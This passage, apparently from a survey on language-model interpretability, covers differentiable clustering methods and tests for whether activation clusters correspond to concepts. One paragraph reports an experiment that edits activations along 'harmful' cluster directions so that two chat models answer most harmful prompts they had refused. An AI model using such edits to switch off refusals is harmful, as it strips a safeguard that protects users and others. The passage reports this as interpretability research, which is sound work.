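Stewart and colleagues start from single linkage, a type of hierarchical clustering that always merges the two clusters with the closest pair of members. They treat the activations as the nodes of a graph, with an edge between every pair, and give each edge a similarity $S_{ij} = -\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2$. A *forest* is a set of edges without loops, and each connected part of it is a cluster. Single linkage with $k$ clusters finds the forest with the largest total similarity among all those with $k$ parts:

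$$A^*(S) = \arg\max_{A \in \mathcal{F}_k} \sum_{i<j} A_{ij} S_{ij},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if the forest contains the edge and 0 otherwise.

Kruskal's algorithm solves this problem exactly and, unlike k-means, needs no starting centroids. It goes through the pairs from the most to the least similar, adds each edge unless its ends are already connected, and stops after $n-k$ edges. For example, given the points 0, 1, 2, 10 and 11 and two clusters, it adds the edges 0–1, 1–2 and 10–11, each with a similarity of −1. The clusters are {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11}, and the edges' total similarity is −3. To get a single cluster, the algorithm would skip 0–2, whose ends are already connected, and add 2–10, with a similarity of −64.

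### A gradient from random noise

The forest depends only on the order of the similarities, so a tiny movement of a point normally leaves it unchanged and the gradient is zero. Stewart and colleagues therefore add random noise $Z$ to the similarities, find the best forest, and average the result over many draws:

$$A_\varepsilon(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[A^*(S + \varepsilon Z)\big].$$

Each entry of the average is the probability that the forest contains that edge, and it changes smoothly as the points move.

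Suppose a sixth point lies at $x = 5.9$. Its similarity is −15.21 to the point at 2 and −16.81 to the point at 10, so without noise it joins the left cluster. With independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\varepsilon$, it joins the left cluster with a probability of almost exactly

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{96 - 16x}{\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\varepsilon = 1$ this is 0.87, and the derivative with respect to $x$ is −2.4. Moving the point 0.01 to the right therefore lowers the probability by about 2.4 percentage points.

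The size of the noise plays the same role as the temperature of a softmax assignment. Well-separated clusters produce almost no gradient. Without the sixth point, for example, noise of this size would almost never change the two clusters, because the weight of the edge 2–10 is 63 below the weights of the edges it would have to replace.

No derivative has to pass through Kruskal's algorithm itself. The first author's tutorial, *A step-by-step guide to Differentiable Clustering for Deep Learning*, gives a formula that uses only the forests and the noise. For Gaussian noise it becomes

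$$\frac{\partial A_{\varepsilon,ij}}{\partial S_{uv}} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A^*_{ij}(S + \varepsilon Z)\,Z_{uv}\big].$$

### Learning from a few labelled pairs

People can often say that two examples belong together without being able to name every cluster. The loss compares the best forest overall with the best forest that respects such judgements:

$$L = F_\varepsilon(S) - F_\varepsilon(S;\text{labels}).$$

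Here $F_\varepsilon$ is the average total similarity of the best noisy forest. The gradient with respect to the similarities is the difference between the two average forests.

Suppose someone says that 2 and 10 belong together. A forest with two parts that connects them must use the edge 2–10 and has room for only two of the three short edges. Its total is −66, so the loss is about 63. The three short edges are equally good, so with a little noise each appears in two thirds of the forests:

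| Edge | Best forest | Average forest with 2 and 10 together | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1–2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 10–11 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2–10 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Gradient descent raises the similarity of 2 and 10 and slightly lowers the other three similarities, which moves 2 and 10 towards each other. If the person had said that 0 and 2 belong together, the two forests would be the same and the gradient would be zero. Labels change the network only if they conflict with the clusters it produces in at least some of the noisy draws.

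To follow the labels, the software processes the required pairs first and rejects edges that would join points people want to keep apart. According to the tutorial, this method does not always find the best forest.

Stewart and colleagues tested the method on images. With all labels available, a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs produced clusterings that correctly joined or separated 93% of the pairs in a batch. With ten equally common classes, putting every image in its own cluster would score about 90%, so a better comparison is the same network architecture trained as an ordinary classifier. With 1,000 labels and none for six of the ten classes, the clustering method made fewer errors than the classifier did with 10,000 labels covering all classes. However, half of each batch for the clustering method consisted of unlabelled images, which the classifier never saw, so the experiment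 doesn't separate the benefit of the clustering from that of the extra images.

### Large batches and chains of points

The image experiments used batches of 64, which contain 2,016 pairs. With 100 noise draws and two forests per draw, each training step builds 200 forests. This is practical for small networks, and training one on handwritten digits took less than 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. But a batch of 10,000 activations has 50 million pairs, and one noisy copy of their similarities takes 200 MB. Stewart and colleagues say their implementation can't train on very large batches, although they regard this as an engineering problem.

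Single linkage can also merge two distinct groups when a chain of intermediate points connects them. If we add points at 4, 6, 8 and 20 to the original five, no gap between 0 and 11 is larger than 2. With two clusters, single linkage then puts everything from 0 to 11 in one cluster and the outlier at 20 in the other. In a language model, ambiguous tokens could form such a chain between two concepts. But chaining also lets a cluster follow a curve, such as a circle of months, which k-means would cut into pieces.

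A synthetic experiment by Stewart and colleagues shows the weakness and a possible remedy. They drew 60 points from four groups in two dimensions and added two coordinates of noise. Single linkage then put most of the points in two clusters and made two isolated points into separate clusters. Next they learned a linear map from the four coordinates to two, using the known groups as labels. After 25 batches, single linkage made no errors on new points. A researcher could learn a similar map for frozen activations to reduce the influence of coordinates that dominate the distances but carry little meaning.

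### The centres as a fixed point

K-means allows a different approach. Let $F(\mu, X)$ be one update of soft k-means: it computes the assignment weights from the centres $\mu$ and returns the weighted means of the activations $X$. The algorithm has converged when another update changes nothing:

$$\mu^* = F(\mu^*, X).$$

*Unrolled* differentiation treats the updates as successive layers of a network and backpropagates through all of them. *Implicit* differentiation uses only the final equation. Differentiating both sides with respect to $X$ gives

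$$\frac{d\mu^*}{dX} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial X} + J\,\frac{d\mu^*}{dX}, \qquad J = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \mu}\Big|_{\mu^*},$$

and solving for the derivative gives

$$\frac{d\mu^*}{dX} = (I - J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial X}.$$

The term $\partial F/\partial X$ is the effect of moving the activations while the old centres determine the weights. But when the centres move, the weights change, which moves the centres again. The inverse adds up these effects, since $(I-J)^{-1} = I + J + J^2 + \dots$. The sum converges if all eigenvalues of $J$ have magnitude less than 1, which also ensures that the updates converge if they start close enough to the fixed point.

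A one-dimensional example shows how much the further effects matter. Put two activations at $-s$ and $s$. By symmetry, the centres are at $-m$ and $m$, with

$$m = s\tanh\!\left(\frac{2sm}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. The table shows how fast the positive centre moves as $s$ increases from 1, first exactly and then with the inverse left out:

| Temperature | Centre | Exact derivative | Without the inverse |
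|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.958 | 1.34 | 1.12 |
| 1.9 | 0.379 | 7.29 | 0.72 |

At a temperature of 2, the centres merge at zero. Just below that temperature, a small movement of the activations has a large effect on the centres, and the shortcut misses nine tenths of that effect. At low temperatures the shortcut is accurate, but differentiating through soft k-means adds little information about the centres. Hard k-means already has a derivative of exactly 1 in this example, because each centre is the mean of its members.

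The whole calculation is also unnecessary if the loss is the k-means loss itself. The centres minimise that loss, so a small change in them doesn't affect it to first order, and training can treat them as constants. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* gives a gradient for a smoothed version of the loss, and this gradient also needs only the current assignment weights. The derivative of the centres matters for other losses, such as the error of a later layer that takes the centres as input.

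### Memory and the one-step shortcut

Backpropagating through every update requires storing the assignment weights from each one. With $T$ updates, $N$ vectors and $K$ clusters, the memory needed grows as $TNK$, compared with $NK$ for implicit differentiation (Jaffe, Singh and Bullo, 2023, *IDKM*). For a million activations and 600 clusters, one set of weights takes 2.4 GB, so storing the weights from 30 updates takes 72 GB.

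Computing the exact inverse directly takes a lot of memory. For 600 centres with 768 dimensions, $J$ has 460,800 rows and columns, and storing it would take about 850 GB. Software can avoid building the matrix by solving only for the inverse's effect on a single gradient vector, but this requires another iterative calculation.

The shortcut is to drop the inverse. In code, the algorithm runs to convergence without recording gradients, then does one more update with gradients on. Wilder, Dilkina and colleagues (2019), in *End to end learning and optimization on graphs*, proved that for soft k-means the error of this shortcut shrinks exponentially as the assignments become firmer and the clusters better separated. They also point out that any fast k-means program can find the centres, even if it isn't differentiable, as long as the centres are a fixed point of the soft update. This weakens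 the case for special differentiable algorithms, because even a loss on the finished clusters needs only one differentiable step after ordinary clustering.

Wilder and colleagues used the shortcut to find communities in networks with missing links. Their system learned a vector for each node, clustered the vectors and trained them to make the resulting communities as good as possible. It scored highest on all five networks. On one network of papers, it scored 0.54, while the best alternative scored 0.20. Given the complete networks, it led by even more on three of the five, but a standard algorithm came within 0.01 of it on the fourth and beat it by 0.01 on the fifth.

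Jaffe and colleagues clustered a network's weights to compress it. On a small digit classifier, the implicit gradient gave higher accuracy than the unrolled one in two of five settings and lower accuracy in three, with gaps of up to about four percentage points. The main advantage of the implicit method was its lower memory use, which let it compress a larger network, ResNet-18, on hardware where the unrolled method ran out of memory.

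### Slot attention

The best-known use of soft k-means inside a network is slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, designed to find the objects in an image. The input is a set of vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, one for each image position. The output is $K$ vectors called *slots*, which play the role of centroids. The slots start at random positions drawn from a learned distribution, and the module usually repeats three steps three times:

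1. Compare each input with each slot $s_k$ through learned linear maps $a$ and $b$, and apply a softmax over the slots: $q_{ik} \propto e^{a(x_i)\cdot b(s_k)/\sqrt{D}}$. The slots compete for each input, because its weights sum to one.
2. For each slot, compute the weighted mean of the inputs after another linear map.
3. Feed this mean and the old slot into a small recurrent network, which produces the new slot.

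Soft k-means uses distances in the first step and moves the centroid to the mean in the third. Slot attention instead learns the similarity measure and the update rule. Its compute grows as $TNKD$, as in k-means.

On three sets of synthetic images, Locatello and colleagues measured how well the slots matched the true objects, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. Slot attention scored 98.8, 91.3 and 99.5, although the last figure excludes one failed run. An ordinary network in its place scored 60.4, 60.3 and 25.1.

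The original version backpropagates through every iteration, and training is often unstable. Chang, Griffiths and Levine (2022), in *Object Representations as Fixed Points*, applied the one-step shortcut, which takes one extra line of code. The memory and time for the backward pass then no longer depend on the number of iterations. They trained a model to reconstruct images from their slots and measured the squared error:

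| Images | Unrolled | One-step |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Mirror (synthetic) | 67.0 | 10.7 |
| ShapeStacks (synthetic) | 312 | 109 |
| COCO (photographs) | 1,822 | 1,659 |

The one-step version also trained stably without gradient clipping, a standard safeguard that limits the size of each update. Unrolling a single iteration was stable too, but its error on CLEVR was twice that of the one-step version with seven iterations. Chang and colleagues have no proof that slot attention converges, though the slots almost stopped changing in their experiments. On the photographs, better optimisation did not produce better concepts, since neither version's slots consistently matched recognisable objects.

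Later work continued to modify the module. *Shepherding Slots to Objects* (2023) tries to make it more stable by refining the attention scores before the softmax and predicting an image position for each slot. *Neural Slot Interpreters* (2024) describes slots computed from the features of existing vision networks, which is closer to clustering a model's activations.

The main limitation of slots for concept discovery is that each slot belongs to a single input. Locatello and colleagues designed slots so that any slot can hold any object. The third slot may hold a red cube in one image and a blue ball in the next, so a researcher could not give it one concept name for the whole dataset. Finding concepts would require clustering the slots again across inputs or giving each slot a fixed identity.

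### Slots for text

*Inducing Meaningful Units from Character Sequences with Slot Attention* (Behjati and Henderson, 2021) applies slot attention to the activations of a transformer that reads text one character at a time, to look for units such as "play" and "-ed". Starting all slots from one shared distribution worked poorly, which Behjati and Henderson attribute to the large number of units in a language. They moved towards fixed slot identities by giving each slot its own learned starting point, and added a penalty that switches off unneeded slots. Simple classifiers could then recover some information about standard word pieces from the slots. They trained the transformer together with the slots, so the units describe a new model rather than an existing one.

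Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, built a text classifier with 20 learned prototypes that are the same for every text. The prototypes compete for the token activations of RoBERTa, an older language model, and the classifier sees only the total attention that each prototype receives. The equations contain a single round of attention, so this is a soft assignment and not a solver that runs to convergence. The training is more relevant here, because it uses judgements about whether the concepts make sense:

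1. GPT-4o reads the ten texts with the most attention for a prototype and describes what they share.
2. GPT-4o-mini uses the description to highlight matching tokens in 100 other texts.
3. A loss penalises differences between the highlights and the prototype's attention, with more weight for prototypes that matter more to the classifier.

Sun and colleagues report accuracy comparable to or better than that of ordinary classifiers, and concepts that people found easier to understand. But if GPT-4o can't interpret a prototype, training pushes the prototype's attention towards zero. This makes the explanation tidier, but it could remove an unfamiliar distinction that the classifier needs. Researchers using unsupervised methods may hope to find such distinctions.

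### Possible uses for concept discovery

With a differentiable solver, a researcher could adapt the clusters of a frozen language model's activations to a few human judgements of which pairs are alike. The researcher would train a linear map of the activations, as in the experiment with noisy coordinates, until the clusters agreed with the labelled pairs. A simpler loss could pull together the pairs that people consider alike and push the other labelled pairs apart. Clustering also takes account of the unlabelled activations around each pair, which could help when labels are scarce. Stewart and colleagues did not compare their method with such a pairwise loss, so it is unclear how much the clustering would contribute.

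The clusters could also be trained to preserve the model's output. One could replace each activation with the centre of its cluster, measure how much the next-token predictions change, and adjust the map to reduce that change. But if the centres are free parameters, gradient descent can train them directly, as in a codebook. Differentiating through the solver is useful only if the clusters must be the result of a particular algorithm, for example so that other researchers can reproduce them from the mapped activations.

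No published work appears to apply perturbed spanning forests to language-model activations, and batch size is one likely obstacle. If 1,000 concepts are equally common and each token has one of them, a random batch of 64 tokens contains only about two pairs that share a concept, which leaves almost nothing to cluster. A batch of 10,000 would have about ten tokens for each concept, but with the settings used in the image experiments, each training step would have to build 200 forests, each from 50 million pairs.

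Small batches would be enough for a narrower question, such as studying the senses of "bank". A researcher could fill each batch with occurrences of that word and label a few pairs. Soft k-means with the one-step shortcut is not limited to small batches, because the resources it needs grow with the number of activations times the number of clusters, and a million activations fit on one large GPU.

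## Testing whether clusters are concepts

A clustering method returns groups whether or not the network represents anything that corresponds to them, so each group needs several tests, and passing one doesn't guarantee passing the next. People should be able to recognise what the group's members share. The same group should reappear when a researcher repeats the clustering, and it should look better than groups from a meaningless control. Finally, moving an activation into the group should change the model's output in the way the group's description predicts.

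An informal study from 2026 tested both the coherence and the causal effect of ordinary k-means clusters. Its author collected residual-stream activations from layer 20 of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50,000 documents. After centring and normalising the activations, the author divided a sample of one million into 64 clusters, then split every cluster in two five times to reach 2,048.

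### Telling real clusters from decoys

Many of the Qwen clusters looked sensible. One of the original 64 contained mostly nouns, and later splits separated objects, spaces, groups and abstract ideas. To measure coherence, the author gave a language model two sets of 20 text snippets, each with one marked token. The snippets in the real set all came from one cluster, while the decoy set had one snippet from each of 20 other clusters. The language model had to pick the real set.

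Over 500 trials, the judge was right about 97% of the time for the clusters, compared with about 79% for features of a public SAE trained on the same layer. If the judge recognises the real set in a share $r$ of trials and guesses in the rest, its accuracy is $r + (1-r)/2$. On that assumption, it recognised about 94% of the clusters and 58% of the SAE features.

The author points out that this comparison favours the clusters. The judge saw the 20 snippets closest to each cluster's centre, or the 20 on which each SAE feature was strongest. With 64 clusters, each had about 161,000 candidates, so the judge saw the top 0.01%. Each of the SAE's 65,536 features had about 39 candidates, so the judge saw roughly the top half, including weak activations that are often hard to interpret. Even with 2,048 clusters, each would have about 5,000 candidates and the judge would see the top 0.4%. Drawing snippets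 at random from all the members of each cluster or feature would be fairer.

The decoys were also easy to tell from real clusters, because snippets from 20 different clusters rarely have anything in common. A cluster can therefore pass just because its members share a word. For example, several of the clusters contain only uses of "in", with one for uses after a verb, one for medical texts and one for the start of a sentence. A judge could recognise any of them from the marked word without noticing the context.

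The test also cannot detect a meaningless boundary. When the author split the cluster of verbs, "is", "was", "are" and "be" appeared in both halves, yet both would probably still pass. A harder test would take decoys from the nearest cluster, with the same marked words as the examples from the cluster being tested.

Another approach is to write a description of the cluster and check whether the description predicts which new texts belong to it. Researchers often use language models to do this for SAE features. A model describes a feature from examples, and a model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active. The accuracy of these predictions is the *automated interpretability score*.

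### Finding the same clusters again

K-means can converge to different clusters from different random starts. A repeatability test therefore runs it several times and looks for each cluster's counterpart in the other runs. Clusters have no natural order, so cluster 12 in one run may be cluster 507 in the next. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the largest total similarity between the centroids $\mu_k$ of one run and the centroids $\nu_k$ of another:

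$$\max_\pi \sum_k \cos\big(\mu_k, \nu_{\pi(k)}\big).$$

Suppose two runs produce two clusters each, with these similarities:

| | Cluster X | Cluster Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Cluster B | 0.85 | 0.30 |

If each cluster in the first run is matched to its nearest counterpart, A and B are both matched to X, and nobody notices that Y has no partner. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A with Y and B with X, for a total of 1.65 instead of 1.20.

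Without centring, the offset shared by all the activations would make unrelated clusters appear to match. A more direct method is to assign the same new activations to clusters using each set of centroids, then compare the members of each pair of clusters.

The *adjusted Rand index* summarises the agreement between two whole clusterings and needs no matching. The ordinary Rand index, $\mathrm{RI}$, is the share of pairs of activations that both clusterings treat alike, either together in both or apart in both. This can be misleadingly high. Two unrelated clusterings with 64 equal clusters agree on about 97% of pairs, because most pairs are apart in both. The adjusted version, which *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) uses to compare word clusters with known categories, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

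$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{\mathrm{RI} - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{RI}]}{1 - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{RI}]}.$$

The adjusted index is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the six-point example, the leader algorithm produced {A, B, C} and {D, E, F} from one order of the data and {A, B, C, D} and {E, F} from another. These clusterings agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, so $\mathrm{RI}$ is 0.67. Random clusterings with the same sizes would have an average $\mathrm{RI}$ of 0.51, so the adjusted index is 0.32.

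*Clozing the Gap* (2026) used this index to compare five k-means runs on GPT-2's vocabulary. Agreement fell as the number of clusters grew, but stayed far above chance. The runs clustered vocabulary items, not activations in context.

A stable average score is weaker evidence. In *JE-IRT* (2025), k-means clusters of exam-question vectors matched the exam subjects about equally well from all ten random starts. But the silhouette scores were low, so the questions didn't form clearly separate groups. Different clusterings can also have the same average score, so a researcher still has to compare the clusters themselves.

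### How unstable are SAE features?

Researchers have studied the repeatability of SAE features much more than that of clusters. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They used the Hungarian algorithm to match features between SAEs, once by their encoder vectors and once by their decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, two SAEs with 32,768 features shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the share was 30%.

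Features that did not reappear were often still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 for predicting where the feature was active, but its similarity to the matched feature in the other SAE was only 0.10. So a good description is not evidence that another run would find the same feature.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Under a looser matching rule that compares only the decoder's vectors, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs on average. Most features were stable and reappeared almost every time, while a smaller, unstable group almost never did. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even though four times as many unstable features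 were removed to make up for their being active less often. Unstable features responded more often to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

The amount of training data matters too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a strict match rose from 2% with 5 million activations to 29% with 50 million. Even with 5 million, the reconstructions were nearly as useful to the language model as those of the reference SAE. Readability did not reliably improve with more data, and in several settings it was higher with less.

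Small sets of features can be much more stable. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), 93.3% of features matched across five random starts when the SAEs had only 15 features. Changes to training may also help. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better stability after tying each encoder vector to its decoder vector. Percentages from different studies are hard to compare because the matching rules differ. For example, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both the share of features with any sufficiently similar counterpart and the share that also pass the stricter rule of Paulo and Belrose.

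### Are clusters more repeatable?

The closest equivalent for clusters of language-model activations is Rumbelow's comparison of five data orders, described earlier. Large, compact regions reappeared more reliably than small or diffuse ones. The Qwen study didn't repeat its clustering and lists this as future work. It is unclear whether k-means clusters are more stable than SAE features when both are matched by the same rule and have similar numbers of units.

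*Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) gives a simple example of such a test. It reran k-means with four clusters from 50 random starts, matched the new clusters to the original ones, and assigned to them 251 examples from a model whose data had not been used in the clustering. In 42 of the 50 runs, the largest group of these examples fell in the same cluster as in the original analysis. A researcher with thousands of clusters would need a result like this for each one.

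Some clusters can't be reproduced reliably because different ways of dividing the activations fit equally well. If activations form a round cloud in two dimensions and k-means splits it in two, every straight cut through the middle gives the same loss, so two runs may cut it at right angles to each other. Each half from one run then shares only half of its members with either half from the other. Rumbelow suggests that this kind of instability may be unavoidable in large, evenly filled regions. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in SAEs, where the unstable features of different runs spanned largely the same subspace but divided it into different directions. When a cluster fails to reappear, merging it with its neighbours may therefore still give a stable group, which is worth checking.

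### Networks that have learned nothing

Even coherent, repeatable clusters may come from the text rather than from anything the network learned, as Plate suspected of Elman's averages. A researcher can test this by applying the same method to a network with random weights.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for SAEs on the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several altered versions:

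- the model at the start of training
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- a model with random weights except for the learned vectors that represent each token at the input and output
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every input token's vector

In the larger models, the automated interpretability scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained network. Only the version with noisy inputs scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks did noticeably worse.

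A likely reason is that a random network still starts from the same vector whenever it reads the same word. Occurrences of "in" can therefore stay close together in the later layers, and a description such as "the word *in*" predicts them well. Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. They used the entropy of the feature's activity over tokens, which for a cluster becomes

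$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of members with token $t$. A cluster that contains only "in" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, the entropy of the features rose in later layers. In the random models it stayed low, which suggests that their features were mostly tied to single tokens.

Entropy can miss context, though. The Qwen cluster for medical uses of "in" also has an entropy of 0, but its members share a medical context as well as a word. A researcher could check whether clustering a random network's activations separates medical uses of "in" from other uses equally well.

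The Qwen study had no random-network control. Some of its clusters consist of a single word, so a random network might well pass the decoy test too. Boubekki and colleagues ran this control in the image experiment described earlier. The small network showed most of its agreement with labelled objects even without training, but training clearly increased it.

If a method finds equally coherent groups in a trained network and in one with random weights, their coherence doesn't show that training produced them. The trained network may still use the groups, since information about the current word helps predict the next one.

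### Random directions and random centres

Another control keeps the trained network but limits what the interpretation method can learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with parts of their weights fixed at or near random values. The best of these baselines scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. On a test of editing facts about places, the baselines scored 0.73 and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72.

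The case against SAEs is somewhat weaker than these numbers suggest. In the most successful baseline, training could move each direction until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8. The direction could then be $0.8r + 0.6l$, where $r$ is the random direction and $l$ is any perpendicular direction learned in training, so there was still a lot of room for learning. With completely fixed directions, the editing score fell to about 0.6, and in another type of SAE the explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Learning the directions therefore helps, but high scores alone can't show how much.

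The equivalent control for k-means is to choose random activations as centres and assign every other activation to the nearest one, without updating the centres afterwards. Some of these clusters will probably be coherent, because real activations occur in meaningful contexts. If the control clusters pass the decoy test as often as k-means clusters do, fitting the centres has not improved coherence.

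### Replacing an activation with a cluster centre

The tests so far leave the model's computation unchanged. To test whether a cluster affects the output, the author of the Qwen study replaced the activation of the last token in a prompt with one in the direction of a cluster's centre. If $m$ is the mean of all activations and $c$ is the unit vector from $m$ towards the centre, the replacement for an activation $x$ is

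$$x' = m + \lVert x - m\rVert\, c.$$

The new activation is as far from the mean as the old one, so an unusually large or small distance can't by itself explain a change in the output.

In one of the study's two examples, the prompt ended with "import java", and the model normally continued with a package from the "java" family. After the author inserted the centre of a cluster for "org" in lines of Java code, the model continued with a package from the "org" family. In the other example, the prompt stopped mid-sentence after "was". After the author inserted the centre of a cluster for full stops, the model continued with a capital letter, as if starting a new sentence.

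These examples show that at least two centres carry information that later layers can use. They can't show how common such centres are, because the author chose them. Even if two randomly chosen clusters had both succeeded, the true success rate could be as low as 22% at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate above 95% would take 59 successes in a row.

The intervention also replaces the whole activation, so inserting a real activation from the word "org" would probably have had much the same effect. The examples therefore don't show that the model treats the cluster as a unit. The study also didn't insert the centres of unrelated clusters or random directions for comparison. The projection test discussed earlier had a similar weakness, since a large effect on a classifier did not show that the method had removed one specific concept.

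In an experiment on refusals, Rumbelow clustered the final activations of harmful and harmless prompts without using those labels, then identified the clusters that contained only one kind. At layer 14 of two chat models, she replaced each activation's component along the directions of the harmful clusters with the average component of the harmless ones. Before the replacement, the models refused all 32 harmful test prompts. Afterward, Gemma-2-2B-it answered 88% of them and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 91%.

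As a control, Rumbelow removed an equal number of random directions, and the models still refused every prompt. This control supports the finding only in Llama, which answered 34% of prompts when the harmful directions were removed without adding the harmless component. In Gemma, that removal also had no effect. A better control for the full swap would be to make the same replacement along random directions.

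The experiment also shows that clean clusters can have a weak effect. At layer 18 of Gemma, 99% of harmful prompts were in clusters that contained only harmful prompts, but the swap led to answers for only 22% of the test prompts. Choosing the layer with the cleanest clusters would have missed most of the effect.

### Data with known answers

Nobody knows the correct list of concepts in real activations, so comparing clusters with human labels is only a partial test. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, clustered words such as "hawk" and "penguin" and compared the clusters with categories from psychology experiments. Clusters based on which SAE features the words activated matched the categories no better than clusters based on the raw activations. Neither measure reliably reflected which members people consider typical, such as a robin rather than a penguin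 for birds, so the members nearest a cluster's centre may not be the best examples of its concept.

The choice of clustering algorithm can also matter. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) clustered texts in several languages by their SAE activations. K-means reached an adjusted Rand index of 0.130 against the language labels, while a method that links each point to its nearest neighbours and looks for densely connected groups reached 0.315.

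Synthetic data allow a complete check because the true directions are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active in each vector. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%, almost all of them common ones. An SAE can therefore have a low reconstruction error and still miss most of the concepts.

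This experiment used known directions. To test a clustering method in the same way, a researcher can generate groups of known size and shape, add the complications of real activations, such as a shared offset and a few very large coordinates, and check which groups the method finds. The groups should differ greatly in size, and each should have its own score, because an overall score can hide a missed group. For example, if the data contain two groups of 4,950 points and one of 100, a method that merges the small group into a large one still gets an adjusted Rand index of 0.98.

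Another useful test is to run k-means on data with no groups, such as samples from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. If the clusters in this data are as repeatable as those in the real activations, repeatability is not evidence of separate groups.

Success on synthetic data shows only that a method works when its assumptions hold. Failure is more informative, because a method that can't find well-separated artificial groups is unlikely to do better on a language model's activations.

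### A procedure for accepting or rejecting a cluster

Before clustering, divide the documents into one part for building the clusters, one for choosing and describing them, and one for the final tests. Splitting by document keeps neighbouring tokens of the same text out of different parts. For each candidate cluster:

1. *Repeat the clustering.* Use at least five random starts and different samples from the building part. Match the clusters by their members on the second part of the data. Reject the candidate if its overlap with its counterparts is no better than for clusters of a structureless Gaussian cloud. If merging it with a neighbour gives a stable group, test that group instead.
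2. *Describe and predict.* Write a description from randomly chosen members, not just those nearest the centre. Ask a reader who hasn't seen the examples to use it to separate new members from members of the nearest clusters, with the same marked words where possible. Reject the cluster if the reader can't do this reliably.
3. *Compare with controls.* Repeat the first two steps with randomly chosen centres and with a random version of the network. If the random network has an equally good counterpart, don't claim that training produced the concept.
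4. *Predict the causal effect.* Before changing any activations, write down how moving one towards the cluster's centre should change the output. Test this on several dozen prompts from the final part of the data. As controls, move the same activations equally far in random directions and towards the centres of other clusters. The predicted change should be clearly more common with the chosen cluster, and unrelated outputs should change no more than they do with the controls.

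The random directions used as a control should be drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations. A direction drawn uniformly from the whole space may have little effect just because the model hardly uses it, which makes the control too easy to beat.

A cluster that passes the first two steps but has no clear causal effect can still be a useful description of the activations. The network may represent the property without using it at that layer, or the intervention may be too crude to reveal its use. The researcher can keep the description but shouldn't claim that it explains the model's behaviour.

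The thresholds also have to allow for the number of clusters. If a researcher tests 2,048 meaningless clusters and each has a 5% chance of passing, about 100 will pass. Using a much stricter threshold, or retesting the clusters that passed on new documents, removes most of these false positives.

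## Concepts that do not form clusters

The tests above examine clusters that a method has already found, so they can't reveal a concept that never received its own cluster. Many such concepts are likely, because one activation usually carries several concepts at once, but a hard clustering gives it a single label.

Suppose that 20 concepts are each present or absent independently of the others, and that each one adds its own vector to the activation. Then 20 directions describe every combination, but a clustering that separates them all needs $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ clusters. Even a million activations would leave some of these clusters empty. No cluster would correspond to a single concept, either. If anger were one of the 20, it would be present in half of the clusters, and a researcher would have to notice what those 524,288 clusters have in common.

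With fewer clusters, k-means loses some distinctions. It keeps those that most affect the distances between activations, which may not be the ones most important to the model's computation.

### Strong concepts hide weak ones

Suppose that in a network's activations for film reviews, a French film adds 3 to the first coordinate and an angry tone adds 1 to the second. The four kinds of review then lie at (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1). Separating reviews of French films from the rest puts each point 0.5 from its centroid, for a k-means loss of 1, while separating angry reviews from calm ones puts each point 1.5 from its centroid, for a loss of 9. With two clusters, k-means therefore groups the reviews by whether the film is French, and neither cluster corresponds to anger, even though the second coordinate encodes it perfectly.

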